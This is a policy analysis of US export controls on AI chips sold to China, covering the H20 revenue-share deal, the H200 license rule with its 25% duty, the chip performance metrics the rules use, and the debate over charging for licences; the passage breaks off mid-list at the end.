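# Selling AI Chips to China for a Fee: Licensing Versus Denial in US Export Controls

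## AI chips, export licenses and the three policies

The United States requires a license to export its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on license applications, and from October 2022 its policy was to refuse them. In August 2025 BIS approved exports of two weaker chips, Nvidia's H20 and the MI308 from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump announced sales of stronger chips, the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X, for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Whether the country does better by refusing, licensing or charging is still disputed, and much of the dispute depends on a few technical and legal details.

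### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by passing vast amounts of data through it. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, work that splits well across thousands of arithmetic units. According to the research group Epoch AI, the two core parts of such a chip are a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic die and supply it with data.

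A developer's total computing power is roughly the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. Chris McGuire estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) that the computing power for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Inference also requires chips, and a company that is short of them must serve fewer users or give each user a smaller model.

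Using more chips only partly makes up for using worse ones. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and at that scale the arithmetic units spend part of their time idle while data travels between chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has tried to get around this with the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 chips across 16 racks into one fast system, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's comparable rack. Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 it will make about a quarter as many, each with about a seventh of the computing power on paper, so the chips it makes that year will have roughly a twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

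### How the rules measure a chip

US rules rate a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP): trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Take the H200. Nvidia lists it at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with a footnote. AceCloud's *Nvidia H200 GPU Datasheet* (2026), a reseller's copy of the specification, has the text of that footnote: "With sparsity." Sparsity is a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and it doubles the advertised speed. TPP counts the ordinary rate, about 989.5 trillion, so the sum is:

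989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The 8-bit rate gives the same result. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second with sparsity. Half of that is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. Chips process shorter numbers faster, but multiplying by the bit length cancels the gain. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts.

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip moves data to and from its memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses the term "total DRAM bandwidth" and counts all traffic between the processor and its memory chips, whether or not they share a package. Bandwidth matters most when a model is writing its answer. To produce each fragment of text, the chip must read the model's weights again, along with stored data about the text so far, so slow memory limits its speed even if its arithmetic is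 fast. Reading the user's prompt takes more arithmetic per byte, so slow memory matters less. A chip with high bandwidth can therefore be good at inference even if it is poor at training.

The table lists the chips that matter most to the policy. The MI325X figures come from *BIS Reverses Course*, an explainer by the vendor Introl. The figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C come from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, which cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The TPP figures for the B300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and Huawei's Ascend 950DT are calculated from speeds given by Epoch AI, which are 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second for the B300 and 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the 950DT.

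| Chip | Maker | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | about 2,400 | 4.0 | Announced November 2023 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 15,832 | 4.8 | 2024 |
| MI308 | AMD | – | – | Before July 2025 |
| MI325X | AMD | 20,800 | 6.0 | Late 2024 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | Nvidia | about 54,000 | 8.0 | 2025 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 12,032 | 3.2 | By 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | about 8,000 | 4.0 | Late 2026 |

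The H20 has a small fraction of the H200's arithmetic speed but most of its bandwidth. The MI325X is just under the January 2026 rule's ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, and the B300 is far above both. The B300's TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic, for which Nvidia lists no H200 speed, so the gap between the B300 and the H200 is narrower for work that needs numbers longer than 4 bits.

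Which Huawei chip is best depends on the measure. The 950DT is the newest. *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reported in November that the first computing cluster built on it had just started operating. The chip has faster memory than the 910C but a lower TPP. Epoch AI suggests the TPP is lower because the 950 depends on a less advanced Chinese factory, where smaller dies yield more working chips, whereas many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

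TPP is also a theoretical peak. The 910C has about three quarters of the TPP of Nvidia's H100, which has the same arithmetic performance as the H200. But McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found the 910C performs about 60% as well as the H100. McGuire expected no Huawei chip to beat the H200 before the Ascend 960, then due at the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved one version of the 960 up to the first quarter of 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026).

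### How an export license works

BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which sorts controlled items by technical specification. Advanced AI chips have their own entry, 3A090. Whether a listed chip needs a license depends on why it is controlled and where it is going. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations, including Huawei. Exports to these organizations need a license, which BIS usually refuses.

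If a license is required, the exporter applies through SNAP-R, an online system, and describes the goods, the buyer and the use. The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, also require the application to include the chips' combined TPP, which would be about 15.8 million for a thousand H200s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies then judge the application against a review standard. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge it on its facts, with no presumption of refusal. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied a presumption of denial to China and a presumption of approval to most other destinations that needed a license. Companies headquartered in China faced the presumption of denial wherever the chips were going. According to the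 Congressional Research Service, the 2023 rules clarified that BIS could still consider and approve individual cases under a presumption of denial.

The government can move a chip from denial to licensing without taking it off the control list. The January 2026 rule did this for the H200, which still needs a license but now gets a different review. ECRA lets BIS make such a change without advance notice or public comment, and the rule took effect the day it was published.

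An approval usually carries conditions, which can limit the chip's specifications, the buyer, the quantity or the use. The H200 rule includes all four kinds. Conditions are difficult to enforce in China because BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers there, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Outsiders can check little of this because the law requires BIS to keep certain license information confidential unless the agency finds that release would serve the national interest.

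Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes the advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. US export controls still cover these chips under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to items made abroad using certain US technology, software or equipment. All advanced chip factories use such equipment. BIS applied the rule to Huawei's suppliers in 2020 and extended it to advanced AI chips in October 2022. As a result, Nvidia cannot avoid the license requirement by shipping directly from Taiwan to China, and TSMC may not make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers without permission.

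That second prohibition failed badly at least once. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei used other design companies as go-betweens. The rule remains in force, and BIS kept its worldwide scope in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

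### The denial period, October 2022 to January 2025

Before 2022, US chip controls on China mostly targeted particular companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) controlled exports of whole classes of AI chips to all of China, along with other goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. The bureau gave military reasons, citing China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian technology supports the armed forces, and the use of advanced computing in weapons design and surveillance.

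The rule stopped sales of Nvidia's two leading chips, the A100 and H100, but it applied only to chips that combined fast arithmetic with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the arithmetic speed largely unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the connection-speed test and judged chips by TPP and by performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon. It added the density measure so that designers could not avoid the controls simply by making chips smaller and using more of them. The A800 and H800 now exceeded the limits. Within weeks, Nvidia announced three replacements, the H20, L20 and L2. It reduced the H20's processing performance but kept the fast memory, because the new rule did not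 limit memory bandwidth.

BIS still meant to allow some sales. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that US firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China so long as the best ones stayed out (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Sales of chips below the export threshold were large. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* cites estimates that about one million Nvidia chips, most of them weakened models, were legally delivered to China in 2024, compared with about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B. "Denial" in these years therefore means denial above a threshold, and the threshold changed over time. In December 2024 BIS put controls on high-bandwidth memory itself, which made it harder for Chinese companies to build rival chips.

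The last measure of the period, the AI Diffusion Rule, was meant to keep Chinese companies from getting computing power through third countries. BIS issued it on January 15, 2025, days before President Biden left office. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries could trade AI chips without licenses. Most of the world could buy them up to a cap on total computing power, with easier terms for data centers that BIS had approved in advance. China, Russia and North Korea stayed under a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models.

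Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed most of it only in November 2026, and the controls on direct sales to China remained in place.

### Denial, licensing and charging for access

Denial is a policy of refusing licenses for a class of chips to a given country. It works only to the extent that it keeps the chips out. Chinese companies can still get computing power from smuggled chips, from chips rented over a network from data centers abroad, and from legal purchases of chips just under the threshold, which ran to hundreds of thousands of units in 2024. Denial also reduces US companies' sales. McGuire, who favors the controls, puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue before they began at 20 to 25%. Denial may have a longer-run drawback too, if Chinese buyers who cannot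 get Nvidia chips fund Huawei's growth instead. It is hard to say how much of that growth the controls caused, because Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance in chips before 2022. Denial does leave the US government some leverage, because it can still offer to allow sales in a later negotiation.

Licensing means approving some exports, with conditions. The policy allows for the computing power that China gains from approved sales, so only gains beyond that count as leaks. Such a leak is usually called diversion, which means moving a legally sold chip to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid. Leverage is a harder question, because Washington can stop future shipments but cannot recall chips already delivered. Its hold over a buyer therefore depends on that buyer's continuing need for US chips. The Congressional Research Service summarizes competing views of what sales would do. Some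 people expect them to deepen Chinese reliance on US companies, while others expect them to fill gaps that China cannot yet fill itself. On the second view, licensing gives up part of the US lead.

Charging for access requires a payment to the government as a condition of export. Whether to charge is a separate choice from whether to license or deny, though people often discuss charging as a compromise between the two. The government could license the H200 for free, and a 25% charge does not determine who receives the chips or what they do with them. The charge's effect on leakage depends on its size. A charge high enough to deter buyers would work partly as a denial, while a low one would barely change the number of chips exported and would move some of the profit to the Treasury. Charging also gives the government a financial interest in approving exports, which could make it harder to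 refuse them for security reasons. Some former officials have objected to any bargain that trades national security decisions for revenue. The charge may also face legal problems, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids fees for export licenses.

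## The H20 and the 15% revenue share, 2025

Until April 2025, Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a license because it had designed the chip to stay under the limits BIS set in 2023. Within four months, the US government stopped those sales, promised to allow them again and asked for a share of the revenue.

### From restriction to release, April to July

On April 9 the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 to China, according to Nvidia (2025). Nvidia explained in its quarterly report of August 2025 that the requirement applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or some combination of the two. The 2023 rule had not limited memory bandwidth, so the new requirement closed the gap that Nvidia had used. AMD's MI308 needed a license too. The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a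 Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*). Officials told Nvidia to expect the requirement to last "for the indefinite future."

Nvidia had made the H20 for Chinese customers, so it was left with stock it could not sell and commitments to buy more from its suppliers. It first warned investors of a charge (a reduction in reported profit) of up to $5.5 billion to cover these losses, and later recorded $4.5 billion. H20 sales in the quarter that ended on April 27 were $4.6 billion, about a tenth of the company's revenue. AMD reported an initial charge of about $800 million in its annual report for 2025.

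The administration changed course after about three months. On July 14, a few days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the company announced that the government had assured it of licenses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the decision the next day, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*, by saying that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip, so a ban would only hurt Nvidia's sales and push customers toward its rivals. He also said that Washington had used the restriction as leverage in trade talks with Beijing.

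The claim about an equivalent chip is hard to reconcile with what Bessent had told Congress in June. When asked whether the administration planned to ease its chip controls, he cited the H20 restriction as evidence that it was tightening them, and called the H20 "a very upper-end chip but not the highest-end chip." The chip had not changed by July. The claim has some support, since Huawei's Ascend 910C has about five times the H20's TPP. But the 910C has slower memory, which matters for inference, and Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Even if the two chips were equal, H20 sales would increase the number of chips China could get.

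### The August agreement

The government promised the licenses in mid-July and granted them in August, when the payment deal became public. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, Trump described the negotiation to reporters on August 11. He said Huang had asked to sell the H20 in China, and he had answered that he wanted Nvidia "to pay us as a country something" in return. Trump asked for 20% of the revenue, and they settled on 15%. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) had reported on August 10, citing an unnamed source, that AMD agreed to pay the same share of its MI308 revenue.

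The terms were easier for the companies to accept than they look, because both had already written down chips they did not expect to sell. Selling those chips and keeping 85% of the revenue was much better for them than leaving the chips unsold.

BIS seems to have had little part in the deal. The announcement surprised its officials, and some career staff, including lawyers, learned of the deal from the news. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Biden, said she knew of no precedent. Stephen Olson, a former US trade negotiator, told reporters even "unprecedented" was an understatement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Bid for Cut of Chip Revenue Risks ‘Dangerous World’* (2025).

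One BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. Breaking a license condition violates the export regulations, but an exporter that shipped H20s and kept all the revenue would apparently have broken only an understanding with the president. The government's main recourse would have been to refuse the exporter's next license.

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on an August 27 earnings call that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving a 15% share but had published no regulation requiring it. Exporters therefore had no public rule on when a payment was due, how to calculate it or which part of the government would receive it. In its quarterly report that day, Nvidia warned that any request for a share of revenue might lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors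 that faced no such request. Several former officials doubted that the government could legally charge a fee.

### How much money was at stake

The licenses produced only about $60 million in H20 revenue, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026. Fifteen percent of that revenue is $9 million. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the restriction began, and 15% of that would have been $690 million. Sales fell at least partly because Beijing discouraged purchases.

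AMD did better, reporting about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China in the fourth quarter of 2025 and expecting about $100 million more in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sun (2026). The sales also let the company reverse about $360 million of its earlier charge. The table shows what 15% of each amount would be.

| Chip and period | Revenue from China | 15% share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, August 2025 to January 2026 | about $60 million | about $9 million |
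| AMD MI308, fourth quarter of 2025 | about $390 million | about $59 million |
| AMD MI308, first quarter of 2026 (forecast) | about $100 million | about $15 million |

Together these come to a little over $80 million, but whether the government received any of it is unclear. Nvidia mentions no payment in its account of the H20 licenses, though a company with $215.9 billion in annual revenue could easily leave out $9 million. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was prepared to pay the 15% if it shipped the chips, according to Reuters' *Lisa Su Says AMD Ready to Pay 15% Tax on Exports* (2025). AMD had begun shipping by the end of that month.

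In its quarterly report of August 2026, a year after the deal, AMD still described the 15% as an expectation not backed by a regulation. It also warned that "any request" for a share of revenue could lead to litigation. Read literally, the warning suggests that the government had not yet made a formal request, but this is weak evidence because AMD had used the same sentence in February and companies often repeat risk warnings from one report to the next.

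### The defense of the deal

Officials' most common defense was that the H20 was old. Trump called it "obsolete," and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, said the United States still had a policy of not selling China its most advanced chips. On this view, the administration had only restored the threshold for denial that stood before April, which allowed H20 sales.

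John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, disagreed. He called the H20 powerful and said a bipartisan investigation by his committee had found that it played a significant part in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek. The chip's fast memory supports his view for inference. Even a chip several steps behind Nvidia's best can be among the best that a Chinese company can buy.

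Trump argued that the public should get something for the release. Cytera and Rostoum, two fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis, took opposite sides in a collection of short comments on the deal. Christopher Cytera, who has worked in the semiconductor business for three decades, argued that export controls speed up the target country's efforts to do without foreign suppliers. His example was Huawei, which developed its own coding method for 5G networks by hiring academics and spending heavily on research. He reasoned that if China will build its own AI chips whatever Washington does, US taxpayers may as well collect some money in the meantime. He suggested that the government could invest it in defense electronics or in fields where China leads, such as drones.

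Cytera described the payment as an export tariff that makes the chips more expensive for Chinese buyers. It does so only if Nvidia and AMD can raise their prices. Otherwise the money comes out of their own revenue, and both companies warned investors that a payment could raise their costs. Higher prices would make Huawei's chips cheaper by comparison, which would work against the administration's other main argument, that the United States should want Chinese developers to use American chips.

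Lutnick put that argument most bluntly, saying the aim was to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack," meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Adapting software written for one company's chips to run on another's takes work, so developers who start with Nvidia tend to stay, and Huawei loses both the sales and the users. Bessent also wanted to avoid a "digital Belt and Road," in which Huawei would equip other countries much as Chinese companies have built ports and railways abroad. Nvidia made the same point by citing 5G, where it said America had lost its lead in telecommunications.

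Some evidence suggested that Chinese companies wanted the chips. Matthew Eitel, a colleague of Cytera and Rostoum, said that problems with Huawei chips had forced DeepSeek to delay a model, and that the Chinese authorities were struggling to persuade AI companies to give up American chips. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, quoted Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, who said that private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent "really need those chips" and that he did not believe government guidance would stop them buying them. Nvidia's $60 million of sales suggests that he was wrong about the H20, though the licenses also limited which customers could buy it.

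The argument about dependence also fits poorly with the argument that the chip was obsolete. If Huawei already sells an equivalent, developers have less reason to rely on Nvidia's. A defender could answer that Nvidia's software and its ability to supply chips in bulk still matter a great deal. But then the H20 gives China something it lacks, and the administration would need to show that the dependence outweighs the added computing power. Sales of $60 million are too small to show whether it does.

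Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that US companies, small businesses and universities were waiting months or even years for AI chips while Nvidia prepared to ship to China. Her objection applies better to newly made chips than to the H20s Nvidia already had, which it had built for China and then written off.

### Putting a price on a security decision

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, said that if sales of advanced chips to China endanger national security, the government should prohibit them, not make money from them. The 15% payment does not reduce the danger, since the buyer gets the same chip and can use it in the same way. If the sales are harmless, it is hard to see why they should need a license, let alone a payment.

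That leaves out the cases in between, where a sale carries some risk and some benefit and officials have to decide which is larger. Cytera's argument in effect counts the revenue among the benefits. Ed Gresser, a former US trade official now at the Progressive Policy Institute, accepted in *‘Export control’ decisions ought to be made on ‘national security’ grounds* (2025) that most licensing decisions are of this kind, but argued that revenue should still have no place in them. He pointed out how much BIS already has to judge. Its staff of about 600 decided 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023, roughly 100 a day. For each, they must understand the technology, estimate what a refusal would do to an adversary and what lost sales would do to American research, and weigh the results. They rarely have all the information they want.

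In Gresser's view, a financial interest can distort these judgments in both directions. The government may approve a risky export because it brings in money, or hold back a safe one until the company agrees to pay. Companies learn that money can ease an approval, which invites corruption. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, warned of the first danger, that agencies would approve harmful exports "because they want the cash." Jeannette Chu, a former BIS adviser now at the National Foreign Trade Council, asked how the administration would make sure that officials still decided licenses on the facts.

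The order of events counts against Harrell's warning in this case. By mid-July, before the payment came up in public, the administration had decided to allow H20 sales, and Wang described the 15% as an add-on to a decision already made in the trade talks. The other danger Gresser described fits these events better. The government told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses, then asked for money before or around the time it granted them. It had also called the chip obsolete, so by its own account it was charging for permission to make a harmless sale.

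Some $80 million is so little in the federal budget that it would hardly tempt anyone to take a serious security risk. But Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked why the government should not extend it to other industries. The applications that BIS decided in 2023 covered $26.7 billion of exports, and a 15% charge on all of them would raise about $4 billion a year. An agency or a White House might well come to rely on that much income.

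In August 2025 many observers doubted that the US would loosen the controls further. The analysts who spoke to Gordon saw the deal as a one-off product of the trade talks, and Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, expected criticism from Congress, the press and the bureaucracy to discourage any further weakening. Moolenaar was more worried about the precedent. By December Trump had announced sales of the much faster H200 for a 25% fee, which bears out his concern.

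Other critics expected the deal to make allies less willing to restrict their own exports. The United States relies on other governments to limit what their companies sell to China, especially the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Elly Rostoum argued that the deal showed the Dutch they were on their own, and asked why Europeans should give up sales of lithography machines if Washington would sell export licenses. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, expected allies to ask the same question. Jack Galloway, in the same collection as Cytera and Rostoum, thought the administration itself was unlikely to lift the restrictions on the most advanced machines. Rostoum and Padilla were making predictions, and neither pointed to a government that had loosened its controls because of the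 H20 deal.

### Trading chips for rare earths

The 2025 trade talks gave the administration a different reason for releasing the H20. China supplies about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronics. After Trump raised tariffs in the spring of 2025, Beijing required its exporters to get a license for every foreign sale, and shipments stopped. According to Gordon, the suspension froze industries in the United States and Europe, and the shortage of magnets threatened American carmakers and defense companies.

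By late May Washington had added its own pressure by extending its export controls to chip design software, aircraft parts and some chemicals. The two governments met in Geneva in May and in London in June. After the London meeting, the United States announced that it would lift certain controls while China eased its restrictions on some rare earths. In July Bessent described the H20 restriction as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London." He had denied in June that the agreement was a quid pro quo, and when an interviewer asked again he called it "all part of a mosaic." Sacks also said the H20 decision was part of the overall trade negotiation.

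Washington got an easing of the rare earth restrictions, but it is difficult to say how much of that was in return for the H20. The United States also relaxed its controls on design software and aircraft parts, and neither side said what each concession was worth. Bessent's account also raises a question about the government's stated reason for restricting the chip in April, which was the risk that it would be used in supercomputers. Officials may have believed in that risk and later accepted it in exchange for concessions, exaggerated it to have something to trade, or changed their minds about the chip, as Bessent's remark about Huawei implies.

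The trade for rare earth magnets is easier to defend than the fee. American weapons makers need the magnets, so the administration could say it had given up a modest security benefit for a larger one. Krishnamoorthi's complaint about selling security for money does not apply to such an exchange. The trade also shows how denial can provide leverage in a negotiation.

Padilla saw lasting harm. The United States had historically kept national security controls out of trade negotiations, and he wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make them negotiable. "They have finally succeeded," he concluded. Once Beijing knows that pressure on rare earths can loosen chip controls, it has a reason to apply it again. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thought the August deal suggested that the government was basing its export decisions on political whim rather than careful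 calculation about Chinese military power. She called this "ruinous" for a working system of export controls.

China's concessions are also easier to withdraw than Washington's. China can tighten its rare earth licensing again at any time, and its customers will take years to build up other sources. Washington cannot take back chips that have already been delivered. Few H20s were delivered, however, because Beijing discouraged the purchases. Either the Chinese government valued access to the H20 less than American negotiators supposed, or it cared more about establishing that the controls were negotiable than about getting the chip.

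## The H200 license rule and the 25% duty, January 2026

Nvidia never paid the 15% the government had requested. Its general counsel, Timothy Teter, told House investigators under oath on December 2, 2026 that the company had refused because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing" behind the request, according to *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026). For the much faster H200, the government replaced the informal request with two legal measures that took effect on the same day in January 2026. A BIS rule set the conditions for a license, and a presidential proclamation imposed a 25% import duty.

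### How the rate reached 25%

President Trump announced the H200 sales on social media on December 8, 2025. According to the law firm Cassidy Levy's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026), he wrote that Nvidia could sell the chip to Chinese buyers that Washington had approved, and that the United States would receive 25%. He also promised conditions to protect national security and said that President Xi Jinping had responded positively, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*.

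It was initially unclear what the 25% was a share of. MeriTalk took it to mean profits, while the law firm Covington (2026) described a revenue-sharing agreement. The government ended up applying it to the chips' customs value.

Jensen Huang told two House committees on December 1, 2026 that "President Trump started at 50 percent" when they were negotiating the rate (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang suggested 15%, the rate in the H20 deal, and accepted when Trump decided on 25%. He would have liked a lower rate, but he called the chance to sell in China "a big gift" and estimated the market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year. He said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25% on the newer Blackwell chips.

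Teter remembered Trump "casting around" and asking what a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25% would do to Nvidia's business. That list does not include 50%, though he and Huang may have been describing different conversations. Huang's memory was also poor on other subjects, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 answers of "I do not recall." In both accounts, Trump was bargaining over what Nvidia could afford. A rate reached that way reflects the value of the Chinese market to Nvidia more than the risk of the sales.

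### What an exporter has to show

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule allows case-by-case review of applications to export the H200 and similar chips to buyers in China or Macau. To qualify for this easier standard, an exporter must file nine certifications or promise to file them before shipping. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem," according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

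The easier standard applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial if an exporter wants to ship the same chip to China directly from Taiwan, or to sell it to a Chinese company's data center in a third country.

The chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS can check both figures easily because manufacturers publish them. The exporter must also report the chip's connection speed, memory capacity and peak power use, and explain any change in the specifications since launch.

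An independent laboratory must confirm the specifications of every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, be free of Chinese control and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample it picks from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

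BIS said in its press release that the test would verify the chip's "performance and security," but the four measures the rule specifies all concern performance. BIS would learn little new from them about a mass-produced chip with a public specification. The test could still catch an exporter trying to pass off a faster chip as an H200.

**The 50% cap.** Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received for use in the United States. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes the limit in units shipped, but the binding text uses total TPP. For a single model the two come to the same thing. Suppose Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to US customers:

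- US total: 1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.832 billion TPP
- Cap for China: half of that, or 7.916 billion TPP
- In chips: 7.916 billion ÷ 15,832 = 500,000 H200s

The rule caps Nvidia's H200 shipments to China at half its US shipments. If Nvidia has shipped 1 million to US customers and 300,000 to China, it can send China another 200,000. Shipping 200,000 more to US customers would raise the cap by 100,000. The count of US shipments goes back to the chip's launch, so Nvidia had built up a large allowance before it applied for its first license. According to Cameron, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 580,000 H200s by November 2026. To ship them all within the cap, Nvidia would need US shipments of at least 1.16 million.

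The cap limits China to a third of the combined US and Chinese total for that one model. It does not count the Blackwell chips that US customers buy, so it is a poor measure of the overall gap in computing power. Covington describes the cap as a limit on exports "under the license," which could mean that BIS tests each license separately. In the example above, two licenses for 400,000 chips each would then both pass. BIS's introduction refers to aggregate shipments of the product, which supports reading the cap as a single running total.

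BIS can check the exporter's figures against the exporter's sales records, but those records may not show where every chip ended up, because some chips reach their users through server makers and other resellers.

The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, so a backlog of Blackwell orders could block H200 exports. This requirement addresses Senator Warren's complaint about the H20 sales, and BIS can check the exporter's claim against order books and delivery times.

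The exporter must also certify that the sale will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. This is much harder to check, because it depends on what TSMC would have made instead. Exporters can easily certify this for chips already in a warehouse, but the requirement matters most for new production, where BIS has to rely largely on the companies' own account of their plans.

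The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No organization on the Entity List may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. The rule uses the export regulations' definition of a military user, so a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies can still qualify as a buyer. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the approved buyers included two companies on that list, Alibaba and Tencent.

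The exporter also has to describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. The exporter must also verify that nobody will transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to an end user not listed on the license, unless BIS approves the transfer. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the rule does not make clear whether that counts as a transfer.

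The exporter gets most of this information from the buyer. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications, though inspections in China are difficult. Teter said he knew of no checks Nvidia had made inside China on where the H200s had gone (Evans, 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*).

Chinese buyers also influenced the terms. Teter said that a senior Commerce official asked him to help work out the terms, and that he sent a draft to prospective buyers and included their edits in a proposal for Washington. Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chair the two House committees, criticized Nvidia for helping companies such as Alibaba negotiate their security conditions. Some consultation is reasonable, because buyers must be able to meet the terms. But these buyers had an interest in loose terms, and they also supply much of the evidence that they are complying.

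BIS expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Agencies make such estimates routinely and often roughly, but 17 minutes is hard to reconcile with the amount of evidence that nine certifications should require.

### The duty and the detour through the United States

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds to be a threat to national security. The department reported on semiconductors on December 22, 2025, two weeks after Trump announced the 25% fee. It recommended an immediate tariff at the same rate on "a very narrow category" of chips, with broader tariffs to follow. Trump imposed the narrow tariff on January 14 in Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing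 Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

The duty applies to chips in two narrow performance windows, and to equipment that contains them:

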